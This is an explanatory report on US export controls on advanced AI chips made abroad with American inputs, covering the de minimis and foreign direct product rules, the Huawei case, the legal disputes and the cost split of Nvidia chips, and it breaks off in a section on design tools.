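# Export controls on AI chips when American inputs sit inside foreign-made products

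## How AI chips are made and what an export control tries to do

An export control is a rule that requires sellers to get a government's permission before supplying certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain buyers abroad. Governments have long applied such rules to weapons and to goods with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, the United States has also applied them to sales of advanced AI chips to all of China. Companies use these chips to train and run artificial intelligence models.

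The United States makes few of these chips. Most are made in Taiwan, with memory from South Korea. But American companies design many of the most advanced ones, and the foreign factories depend on American software and machines. An embedded input is design work, software, intellectual property, a component or a tool that comes from one country and goes into a product made in another. The American controls depend largely on these inputs. Here, the United States is the controlling country and China is the chief target country. Any other state where firms make or trade the goods, such as Taiwan or Malaysia, is a third country. How much computing power can a controlling country keep from a target when it supplies the inputs but the factories are elsewhere?

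### From design to data centre

The H200, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, illustrates most of the steps. Nvidia designs its chips but leaves fabrication to other companies. Its engineers draw up the circuits and check them with electronic design automation (EDA) software, a field in which American firms are strong. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, uses the resulting files to make the chips in Taiwan, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. A company like TSMC that fabricates chips designed by others is called a foundry.

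Chip companies once handled nearly every stage of production themselves. Branstetter (2024), in *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World*, credits the separation of design from manufacturing to TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, who committed the company to selling no products under its own brand. Designers could then give TSMC their plans without helping a competitor, and a generation of American firms emerged that designed chips and had them made in Asia.

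Inside the foundry, machines repeatedly lay thin films on a silicon wafer, project a pattern onto them with light, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed and inspect the result. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists five big suppliers of this equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. Only ASML sells the machine for making the most sophisticated chips. Foundries also buy chemicals and wafers from Japan, Europe and the United States. *The Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, a primer from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, concludes that no region contains the whole chain.

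An AI processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, and leaving it idle is expensive when each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory placed right beside the processor, supplies data faster. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, names SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States as the dominant suppliers. The two Korean firms use American equipment in their factories. Packaging then joins the memory and processor into one unit. Some foundries do this themselves, and other firms only package and test chips.

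Nvidia sells the finished chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell the servers on. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, told a Senate committee on 3 December that this supply chain was very complicated and that no single company could stop smuggling. This account comes from *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German investors' report that relies on Euronews for his testimony. The servers end up in data centres, the largest of which held as many as 100,000 AI chips at the end of 2024. The operator may use the servers itself or rent them out to customers who log in from another country. By then a chip may have changed hands several times, and its final user may never have owned it.

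### Where the work happens and where the income goes

The H200 is made in Taiwan, but most of what a buyer pays for such a chip probably goes to the United States because, as Branstetter observes, American firms do the stages of production with the highest value added. Value added is the income earned at one stage of production, which equals the value of that stage's output minus the cost of inputs bought from suppliers. It pays for wages, profits and the use of the firm's own buildings and machines.

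Here is a chain of three stages with invented prices. For simplicity the memory maker buys nothing in.

| Stage | Cost of bought-in inputs | Selling price | Value added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Memory maker, South Korea | $0 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Foundry, Taiwan (fabricates the processor and packages it with the memory) | $2,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Designer, United States | $5,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 |

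The last column adds up to $25,000, the price the final buyer pays. All of the physical work happens in South Korea and Taiwan, which together earn a fifth of the money, and the American designer earns the other $20,000. Economists call the American share domestic value added in foreign goods (DVA), meaning the part of a foreign-made product's price that is income for suppliers in the home country. One number in the example, HBM's share of the manufacturing cost, is based on a real estimate. Dylan Patel, who heads the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts it at roughly half for an Nvidia AI chip, a figure CSIS cites.

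If the foundry rents an American machine for $50 per chip, American income rises to $20,050 and Taiwanese income falls to $2,450, which hardly changes the table. But if no other machine can do the job, the foundry can't make the chip without it. A country's share of the income is therefore a poor guide to its power to stop production.

### Licences, and a border that the chip never crosses

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the American rules on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. For each controlled item, the EAR set out which destinations, buyers or uses require a licence, which is BIS's permission for the transaction. For advanced AI chips, a licence requirement applied to about 40 countries before November 2026, and to companies headquartered in China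 or with an ultimate parent there, wherever they were buying, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

Whether a licence requirement stops trade depends on how BIS treats applications, and BIS announces its policy in advance. Under a "presumption of denial", an applicant should expect a refusal. CSIS points out that the rule on selling advanced HBM to China, which newspapers call a ban, is a licence requirement with this presumption. Under "case-by-case review", BIS weighs each application and approves some. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China, including the H200, from the presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 still needed a licence, but a seller could now hope to get one.

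The EAR cover more than exports from American soil, because inspectors at American ports would miss chips that move between foreign countries. An H200, for example, can go from Taiwan to a server factory elsewhere in Asia, and from there to Shenzhen, without passing through an American port. The EAR therefore also cover reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use within a single foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposes its licence requirements on exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The legal ground for applying them to a chip made abroad is either its American content or the American technology and tools that its maker used.

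American export controls depend on companies in places like Taiwan to obey them. BIS has only a few hundred employees and relies heavily on companies to police themselves. Branstetter describes how Washington enlisted foreign chipmakers by threatening to cut them off from American inputs, which they needed to run their factories. A foundry with a lot of other business at risk will usually turn away a forbidden customer, but a Chinese company that Washington has already cut off has much less to lose by ignoring the rules.

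One condition of the 2026 licences for the H200 was that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) explains. Chips from Taiwan therefore had to enter the United States before they could go to China, so American officials could stop them at the border. The chips also incurred a 25% tariff on entry.

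### The controls from 2019 to November 2026

- May 2019: BIS puts Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and phones, on its Entity List, the list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.
- 2020: The first Trump administration bars TSMC from making chips that Huawei has designed, on the ground that TSMC makes them with American equipment.
- October 2022: BIS introduces country-wide controls on advanced AI chips for China, and restricts the equipment with which Chinese factories could make their own.
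- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightens the 2022 rule. The chip controls now also apply to foreign subsidiaries of companies with headquarters in China.
- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) adds HBM and claims authority over much more foreign-made chipmaking equipment.
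- January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out checks for foundries and packaging firms. BIS also issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it declines to enforce from May.
- January 2026: BIS begins to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips for China case by case.
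- November 2026: From the 19th, a licence is necessary for chips bound for any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) details. The same rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

### Reach, denial and purpose

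People who argue over whether these controls are "effective" often mean different things by the word. A control has reach if the law covers the item, so that whoever ships it without a licence breaks American law. It achieves denial if the target country ends up with fewer chips, or less computing power, than it would otherwise have had. It serves its purpose if the target country has less military or AI capability as a result. Reach does not guarantee denial, and denial does not guarantee that the control serves its purpose.

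An export control can legally cover a vast range of products without blocking access to any of them. The December 2024 rule potentially covers any chipmaking machine that contains a chip made with American equipment. Taken literally, CSIS notes, that would include a machine built in China by a Chinese firm with Chinese chips, since Chinese chip factories also use American equipment. Washington does not expect to enforce the rule against Chinese firms inside China. It expects American and allied companies to comply, so the rule can block only what those companies would otherwise supply.

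Rented computing exposed a different gap. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy an advanced Nvidia chip for a data centre in a third country, but BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the supplier ships nothing to the user. Under that guidance, a company that was not allowed to buy the chip could still rent its computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the guidance and calls the status of such arrangements before November 2026 "less settled". Counting the chips inside China would miss this rented capacity.

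Chips can also fail to arrive for reasons unrelated to American law. After January 2026 Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Beijing, which wants its companies to buy Chinese processors, then held up imports. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that it gave no reason. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law the 600,000 chips had already reached China, although they had not reached mainland data centres. Any resulting shortage is hard to attribute to the American control, which had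 already let the chips through.

Purpose is the hardest of the three to judge, partly because the stated aims differ. The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites AI models that could help to develop weapons of mass destruction or support cyber-espionage. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media on the grounds that they pose no comparable threat. By that account, the aim is to block only some uses of computing power. CSIS finds three aims in the earlier rules: to cut China off from advanced AI chips, to stop it from making or finding substitutes, and to protect American firms' revenue by allowing sales of less advanced products. The third aim conflicts with the other two because every permitted sale adds to China's computing power. When BIS relaxed the H200 policy, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that controlled sales would strengthen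 the American technology industry, and by that standard a chip sold to China can count as a success.

The success of these controls is also hard to judge. Most sanctions aim to change a government's behaviour and end when it gives way. These aim to hold back a capability, as Branstetter stresses, so no concession marks success. Judging them means comparing China's capability with what it would have been without the controls, which nobody can observe. American Action Forum argues that controls can slow an adversary but should not be expected to stop it, and points to the Cold War, when Western controls delayed Soviet-bloc technology without preventing its acquisition. It also cites the strong models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that clever engineering can make up for scarce chips. Such models refute the claim that controls stop Chinese AI, but they are weak evidence on whether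 controls slow it, because they might have come a year sooner, or been much better, with unlimited chips.

Two assessments from 2024 could both be right because they address different questions. CSIS wrote that successfully cutting China off from HBM would be a devastating blow to its AI ambitions. Branstetter expected the controls to have only a limited, short-run effect on the technology gap. CSIS was describing what would follow if the cutoff succeeded, while Branstetter doubted that the controls would keep working, because sanctions leak and give their targets a strong reason to find substitutes.

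## How American law reaches chips made abroad

The EAR apply to everything on American soil, including goods that are only passing through, and to goods of American origin wherever they are. An AI chip shipped from a Taiwanese foundry to a buyer in Shanghai usually belongs to neither group. American law covers it only if it meets one of two tests for foreign-made goods, both in part 734 of the regulations, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The de minimis rule depends on how much American content a product contains. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) depends on the American technology, software or equipment used to make the product, regardless of their share of its value.

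An item that meets either test is "subject to the EAR". Many such items still need no licence, depending on the destination, buyer and use.

### Counting what is inside: the de minimis rule

The manufacturer calculates the American share of the product like this:

American share (%) = value of controlled American content ÷ value of the foreign-made item × 100

An American part counts as "controlled" only if it would need a licence when shipped on its own to the product's destination. Otherwise its value counts as zero, however much it cost. Both values in the formula are fair market prices, so a manufacturer cannot shrink the share by buying parts at a discount from its own American subsidiary.

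The threshold is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for embargoed countries such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea. A product exactly at the threshold is outside the EAR. For certain products the threshold is zero, so any American content of the specified kind brings them under the EAR. These include some powerful computers, some encryption technology, and goods that contain American military or satellite parts and are bound for countries under an American arms embargo, including China. In December 2024 BIS extended the zero threshold to many chipmaking machines.

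Suppose a factory in Vietnam assembles a network switch and sells it for $40,000. The switch contains $8,000 worth of American chips that would need a licence for China, and $6,000 worth of American power supplies and connectors that would not. For a Chinese buyer the share is 8,000 ÷ 40,000, or 20%, which is below the 25% threshold for China, so the switch is outside the EAR. For an Iranian buyer the power supplies and connectors would probably need a licence too, which would make the share 14,000 ÷ 40,000, or 35%, above the 10% threshold for Iran. Manufacturers can also change the share by replacing American parts. If the controlled chips cost $12,000, the share for China would be 30%, but the factory could reduce it to 25% by replacing $2,000 worth of them with Japanese chips.

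American content enters the formula only if the product incorporates it, and BIS defines incorporation narrowly. The American item must be essential to the product's functioning, customarily included in its sale, and shipped with it. Under the regulation, technology and source code used to design or produce foreign-made goods do not count as incorporated in them.

A chip's American share does not include the design (EDA) software or the etching machine, because the software stays on the engineer's computer and the machine stays in the foundry when the chip goes to the customer. A chip that nobody could have made without American software and machines can therefore have an American share of 0%.

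A chip's American share under the de minimis rule can differ greatly from the share of its price that American companies earn. In the invented example of a $25,000 AI chip, the American designer earned $20,000, or 80% of the price. The American share under the rule could still be zero, because the designer's work on the circuits is technology used to make the chip, which doesn't count, and the physical parts come from Taiwan and South Korea. American software that ships with a chip can count.

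### Tracing how it was made: the foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) dates from 1959. According to Teter's *Out of Control*, a 2026 comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, the rule originally targeted military products made overseas and caused little controversy for sixty years. It has since grown into a family of rules, each with a product condition and a destination or end-user condition. A foreign-made item is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) only if it meets both conditions of the same rule.

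An item can meet the product condition in two ways. It may be the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, which means the immediate result of using it. Or it may come from a factory that is itself such a direct product, or that has a "major component" that is. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential American inspection machine is therefore enough, even if the foundry's other machines are all Japanese or Dutch, provided that the American machine is a direct product of the specified technology. Several of the rules expressly include equipment made outside the United States, so an American toolmaker cannot avoid those rules by assembling its machines in Malaysia.

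Most of the rules also limit the product condition to certain kinds of finished item. Teter points out that this limit narrows a rule far more than the requirement of an American input does, because so many factories rely in some way on American technology. Teter compares the input requirement to contamination, because one American-derived machine taints everything that passes through it.

In most of the newer rules, the destination or end-user condition applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of where the item is going or who will receive it, which in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. A server maker may not know which machines a chip factory used, so BIS publishes a model certificate in which a supplier can declare that its product would fall under one of the rules if it went to a particular destination or buyer. The certificate is optional, and holding one does not excuse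 a company from making its own checks.

The long-standing national security version is narrow on all these points. The finished item must be on the American control list for national security reasons. The American technology behind it must be sensitive enough that the foreign recipient has to give written assurances about its use. The item must also be going to a listed country, such as China.

### The Huawei case, 2019–2020

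After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, sellers needed a licence to send the company anything subject to the EAR. But the listing did not expand the range of goods subject to the EAR, and most of the chips that mattered to Huawei fell outside it. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed processors for phones and AI servers, and TSMC fabricated them in Taiwan.

These chips fell below the de minimis threshold because they contained little or no American hardware that counted. Listing Huawei did not change this, because manufacturers must ignore part 744 of the EAR, which contains the Entity List, when they identify controlled content. An American component that needs a licence only because the buyer is Huawei therefore does not count. The national security version of the FDPR did not cover the chips either, because an ordinary phone processor was not on the control list for national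 security reasons. TSMC continued to supply Huawei for another year.

BIS closed the gap in two steps. In May 2020 it wrote a version of the FDPR for Huawei and its listed affiliates. This covered chips made from Huawei's designs with American software or equipment, even if the chips were not on the control list. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei and ended its shipments in mid-September. The May rule did not cover chips designed by other companies, such as the phone processors of Taiwan's MediaTek. In August 2020 BIS dropped the requirement that the chips be made from Huawei's designs, and BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* dates the present licence requirement to that second rule. The rule now applies if Huawei is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user, or if the item will go into something that Huawei makes or orders.

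Between June 2019 and October 2020, BIS stopped basing its licence requirement on a chip's contents and began basing it on the foundry's tools. TSMC would therefore have needed an American licence in October 2020 to deliver the same chip it could have delivered without one in June 2019, even if the machines had not changed. The control also cut off the supply of chips, at least from TSMC, because the foundry complied.

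A later case shows how far removed the American technology can be from the product sold. Seagate, a hard drive maker incorporated in Ireland, used machines in Singapore to coat its disks. The machines were the direct product of controlled American technology, but sending them to Singapore was legal. Although Seagate could sell the drives almost anywhere without a licence, selling them to Huawei was a violation, as Teter recounts, because of the machines that had coated the disks. Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million.

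### From one company to a whole industry

The Huawei rule originally stood in a footnote to the Entity List, as Global Compliance News' *United States BIS issues final rule to clarify reorganize and correct* (2022) explains, and lawyers still call it the "footnote 1" rule. BIS reused the model for other targets. In February 2022 it issued a version for Russia less than 24 hours after Russian troops crossed into Ukraine, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sorts each version by its American input, its product and its destination. The versions most relevant to chips for China are these, with the two equipment rules of December 2024 added:

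| Version | Foreign-made products | Destination or end user |
|---|---|---|
| National security (from 1959) | Goods on the control list for national security reasons | Listed countries, including China |
| Footnote 1 (2020) | Any | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
| Footnote 4 (2022) | Any | Listed Chinese organisations linked to advanced computing or weapons of mass destruction |
| Supercomputer (2022) | Any | Supercomputers in China or Macau |
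| Advanced computing (2022) | AI chips above set performance levels, computers with such chips, related technology | As of 2024: China and other listed countries; companies with headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever they buy |
| Chipmaking equipment (December 2024) | Listed types of advanced machine | China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries |
| Footnote 5 (December 2024) | Many other types of chipmaking equipment | Listed organisations, and plants in China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries that make advanced chips |

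"Any" in the table still means any product made with the required American technology, software or equipment. Where the word appears, only the buyer or the use limits which of these products the rule covers. An ordinary memory chip made on American machines in a Korean factory can be sold to a Chinese phone maker without a licence, but the same chip needs one if the seller knows it will go into a Chinese supercomputer.

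The advanced computing rule names products and covers whole destination countries, so it can apply even if the seller does not know what the buyer intends. BIS sets the performance levels partly by total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the rule, on paper, to every destination country. The November 2026 rule replaced that worldwide licence requirement with narrower ones, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

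The equipment rules of December 2024 added a new way to meet the product condition. Under the older versions, the finished item must come from American technology or from a factory with American-derived equipment. A chipmaking machine can now qualify if it contains something from such a factory, and BIS specifies that one integrated circuit is enough. Producing a circuit includes packaging and testing as well as fabrication. A deposition machine built in South Korea by Korean engineers, with a Taiwanese control chip worth a few dollars, could therefore be subject to the EAR on its way to China because the plant that tested the chip used one American machine. If the control chip is American, the deposition machine is covered instead by the de minimis rule, which has a threshold of zero in this case. Nearly all modern chipmaking machines contain at least one of these two kinds of chip.

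In January 2025, BIS added a version for the weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. This version treated a data centre with controlled chips as a plant and the weights of certain advanced models as the plant's product. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS removed it in November 2026.

### Four items and two tests

An American-designed AI chip made in Taiwan, such as Nvidia's H200, has an American share near zero under the de minimis rule. But it exceeds the performance levels in the advanced computing rule, which covers it on several grounds because it is the product of Nvidia's own technology and of American design software, and comes from a foundry with American machines. The seller therefore needs a licence to send it to China. Even if TSMC replaced every American machine in its foundry, the rule would probably still cover the chip because of Nvidia's design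 technology. When the licensed H200s pass through an American laboratory for testing, the EAR cover them while they are on American soil, whether or not either rule applies.

A chip that a Chinese company has designed and TSMC makes in Taiwan also has an American share of roughly zero, but American law can reach it through the tools used to design and make it. If the chip exceeds the performance levels and will go to the Chinese designer, it falls under the advanced computing rule because of the foundry's machines, and usually because of the design software as well. The rule can also cover the design files that the Chinese company sends to the foundry before any chip exists. An ordinary phone processor needs a licence if it is for Huawei, because the footnote 1 rule covers any product, but not if it is for a Chinese phone maker that is on no list. The foundry must therefore know what the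 chip can do and who is behind the order. Since January 2025, BIS has also required foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled.

A Dutch machine may well contain less than 25% controlled American content, which would put it outside the EAR under the ordinary de minimis test, as much foreign equipment long was. The one-chip clause of December 2024 now brings almost any listed type of machine under the EAR if it is bound for China. Yet the Dutch seller normally needs only the Dutch government's permission, not an American licence, because BIS exempts equipment from the Netherlands and certain other allies that have their own controls.

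Huawei's Ascend AI chips that are made in China contain almost no American parts and reach Huawei without leaving the country. The footnote 1 rule still requires the Chinese factories that make them to get an American licence before delivering them to Huawei, because the factories use American equipment. Machines bought before the controls also count, since a machine remains a major component of a factory however old it is. Washington cannot expect to enforce this requirement inside China, just as it cannot expect to enforce the equipment rules there.

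General Prohibition Ten of the EAR forbids people to buy, sell, finance, move, service or use an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. On 13 May 2025 BIS issued guidance warning that this could apply to anyone who handles advanced Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It said the chips had probably been designed with American software or made with American-derived equipment, and therefore probably in violation of the EAR. A data centre in Malaysia that installed them without American permission could face penalties, even though Huawei, the factory and the data centre are all outside the United States.

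BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" was a violation. It soon dropped those words and warned of the risks of using the chips. The softer wording fits the legal argument better, because that argument rests on a presumption about how Huawei's suppliers made each chip. A chip designed with Chinese software and made entirely on Chinese machines, from Chinese technology, would meet neither test. For now the presumption is hard to rebut, because few customers could prove which machines a Chinese factory had used. It will probably matter most outside China, to companies that also want to buy from Nvidia or do business in dollars.

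### The dispute over legality

International law generally lets a state regulate conduct on its own territory, conduct with substantial effects there, and the conduct of its own nationals. None of these grounds clearly allows the United States to stop a Taiwanese foundry from selling chips to a Chinese customer. Washington's main defence is the protective principle, which lets a state regulate what foreigners do abroad if it threatens the state's security. The classic examples are counterfeiting a country's currency and spying on it.

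Teter accepts this defence for the FDPR as it stood before 2019, when the rule covered products that the government had identified as dangerous, but objects to the Entity List versions. The government lets a five-year-old laptop go almost anywhere in the world without a licence, so it evidently does not think the laptop dangerous. Teter therefore doubts that national security can explain why nobody may sell one to a company on the list. Teter does concede that the danger may lie in the buyer when the buyer is a missile manufacturer, which any useful product might help. The disagreement is about how many buyers deserve this treatment. By Teter's count, the lists hold more than 150 entities affiliated with Huawei, nearly 100 that allegedly support Chinese AI and over a dozen chip factories, and many of these have large civilian businesses.

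International tribunals rarely second-guess a government's view of its security, but they can ask whether it invokes security in good faith, as a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel did in 2019 in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. Teter's best evidence of bad faith is the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended the Entity List to companies at least 50% owned by listed firms, even if no single listed firm controls them. The rule would cover a company if fifty listed firms each owned 1% of it, but not if its only listed owner held 49%. Washington suspended the rule that November in exchange for a Chinese promise to halt restrictions on rare earth metals. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

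That bargain suggests that Washington can do without the Affiliates Rule. It is weaker evidence about the Huawei rule, which Washington did not trade away. Governments also bargain over measures they think are important for their security, as arms control treaties show.

The footnote 5 rule covers only listed kinds of chipmaking equipment, though Teter's argument treats it as covering any product. The clause that lets a single chip bring a whole product under the rule also applies only to such equipment, so a car or a robot vacuum cleaner does not fall under the Huawei rule merely because it contains a chip made with American tools. The chip itself can fall under the Huawei rule if its seller knows that it will go into equipment Huawei has ordered. Teter's objection remains serious for the footnote 1 and footnote 4 rules, but it is much weaker against the advanced computing rule, which names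 the chips that the government considers dangerous and matters most for AI.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, authorises controls on items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether Americans or foreigners ship them. Teter reads this as permission to regulate items already under US jurisdiction in international law, not to extend that jurisdiction. When a statute is ambiguous, American courts prefer a reading that avoids conflict with international law. The Act also states that controls the United States imposes alone should serve specific security and foreign policy interests. However, the Act is plainly meant to apply abroad, and the only federal appeals court to consider this kind of challenge to an Entity List decision read BIS's powers broadly. That case involved a Chinese textile company listed over human rights abuses, and the court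 ruled only on a preliminary request.

A challenger might have a better chance against the November 2026 rule on rented computing. WilmerHale observes that the rule appears to claim authority over the renting itself, which BIS had earlier treated as a service outside the EAR. BIS had also supported a bill to extend the statute to remote access, apparently because it believed it needed the change.

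Even a good legal argument against the FDPR would be hard to press in court. The International Court of Justice cannot hear a case against the United States on this subject without American consent. The WTO can, but the United States has blocked appointments to its appeals body for years, so the losing side can appeal and leave the case undecided. In American courts, a company would have to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers, before judges who tend to defer to the government on security. Teter rates the chances as poor. Foreign companies have a more practical remedy, which is to stop using American technology if they can find a substitute. Teter presents this as a danger for the United States.

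## Which American inputs an AI chip depends on and how replaceable they are

A company that wants to escape the foreign direct product rule must replace every American input that the rule counts, and some are much harder to replace than others. The inputs that are hard to replace are not always the ones that earn American firms the most money.

### What one chip costs and who earns the money

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation AI chip, costs about $6,400 to make and sells for $30,000 to $40,000. Both figures come from *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, an estimate the research institute Epoch AI had put online by mid-December 2025.

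The B200 contains two large dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI priced the memory at about $15 per gigabyte. It assumed that TSMC charges $17,000 for a wafer of dies and that 40% to 70% of the dies work. Packaging adds to the waste, because when a package fails its test, the working dies and memory inside it are lost.

The split below assumes a price of $35,000, the middle of the range. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* gives similar Morgan Stanley figures for the newer B300, at about $2.5 million for the 72 chips in a rack, or about $35,000 each.

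| Part of the price | Amount | Who receives it |
|---|---:|---|
| HBM | $2,900 | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Packaging | $1,100 | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | TSMC and the memory makers |
| Two working dies | $900 | TSMC |
| Circuit board, power parts, assembly and testing | $500 | Various suppliers |
| Remainder | $28,600 | Nvidia |
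| **Price** | **$35,000** | |

If all of the manufacturing cost went to foreign suppliers, they would receive 18% of the price and Nvidia 82%. Nvidia's share would be 79% at a price of $30,000 and 84% at $40,000.

The American share of the income could be somewhat higher than Nvidia's part, because American toolmakers earn some of what TSMC spends and Micron supplies some of the memory. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* shows Micron memory in this generation, although Micron has large factories in Taiwan and Japan. The share could also be somewhat lower, because Nvidia pays engineers in other countries out of its $28,600. That sum also has to cover research and software, which Epoch AI's cost figure leaves out. Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems, probably at lower margins. Four-fifths is a fair round figure for the American share.

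Memory makers account for a growing share of the cost of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, has 288 gigabytes of memory per chip. The investment bank Bernstein expects this memory to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. At that price, the memory in each chip would cost about $15,000, five times as much as in a B200. Morgan Stanley puts Rubin's price at $55,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*, so memory could account for more than a quarter of the price. However, Bernstein expects Nvidia to pass the increase on to its customers, which would limit the rise in memory's share.

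### How official statistics can lose the designer's income

Statisticians have trouble fitting factoryless firms like Nvidia into official tables of value added. They sort companies into industries and combine company accounts with customs records, but a factoryless firm designs goods without making them, and those goods may never cross its own country's border.

TSMC pays nothing for Nvidia's design files, because Nvidia is the customer, so no sale of American design to Taiwan is recorded. When a B200 is shipped from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico, its customs value may be $35,000, the price that Nvidia charges. If statisticians count that whole sum as output of Taiwan's electronics industry, they count Nvidia's $28,600 as Taiwanese income.

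They might instead treat Nvidia as a trader that buys chips in one foreign country and sells them in another. The $28,600 then counts as American income from wholesale trade and does not appear in the American content of Taiwanese electronics. Tax planning can distort the figures further, because a designer that holds its patents through a subsidiary in a low-tax country will seem to earn its money there.

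The recorded American share of this chip could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 80%, depending on the bookkeeping. The error for electronics as a whole should be smaller, because most products don't have such a large design margin.

### Chip design and Nvidia's software

At the end of 2025, chips designed by Nvidia (67%), Google (18%) and Amazon (11%) provided 96% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford figures that American Action Forum reproduces. Huawei had a small but growing share. American firms are less dominant in the chip market as a whole. They made 53.4% of world sales in 2025, according to a Semiconductor Industry Association figure cited by Opportimes (2026).

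Nvidia's closest rivals, AMD and Intel, are also American, so switching to them does not help a buyer avoid American law. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) compared the best data-centre chips of each year and found that AMD and Intel had narrowed Nvidia's lead, but not by enough to shift the market much. For a Chinese buyer, the nearest substitute may be a weaker Nvidia chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best restricted chip was 23.6 times as powerful as the best unrestricted one, and that the latest policy change cut the gap to 3.54 times.

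China can design its own AI chips. Huawei does, and Dallas notes in *Rethinking Export Controls*, a 2024 Wilson Center paper, that by 2022 the Chinese company Biren had released chips roughly as capable as Nvidia's A100 from 2020. Dallas considers design a relative strength of China's chip industry. Chinese buyers can therefore use existing domestic designs if a foundry can make enough of the chips, though they have to accept worse ones.

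Software also makes Nvidia's chips hard to replace. Programmers write for them with CUDA, a set of tools and ready-made routines that Nvidia has tuned to its own hardware over almost two decades. To move to another chip, they have to rewrite or translate part of their code and tune it again. The more people use CUDA, the more ready-made code exists for it, which gives newcomers a reason to choose it too. Yet Google and Amazon designed chips that don't run CUDA, and those chips provide 29% of the world's AI computing capacity. A large company with good engineers can evidently manage without CUDA, though a small laboratory would find the move much harder.

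### Design tools and ready-made circuits

An AI chip has billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, so engineers rely on electronic design automation (EDA) software. It turns a description of what a chip should do into a layout and checks the layout against the foundry's rules. According to the 2021 figures that Dallas uses, American firms or American-origin technology had over 90% of the world market. The main suppliers are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, the German-owned successor to the American company Mentor Graphics. Chinese firms such as Empyrean sell tools for parts of the work, but a designer needs a complete set that a foundry has approved for its newest process.

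Suppliers can cut off access to EDA software almost at once, because customers hold short-term licences and receive updates partly over the internet. Washington briefly made suppliers cut off China in 2025. Customers also need a process design kit from the foundry, a package of rules and models that describes how the foundry's transistors behave. Foundries revise the kits for their newest processes as often as every month and check the customer's EDA licence each time.

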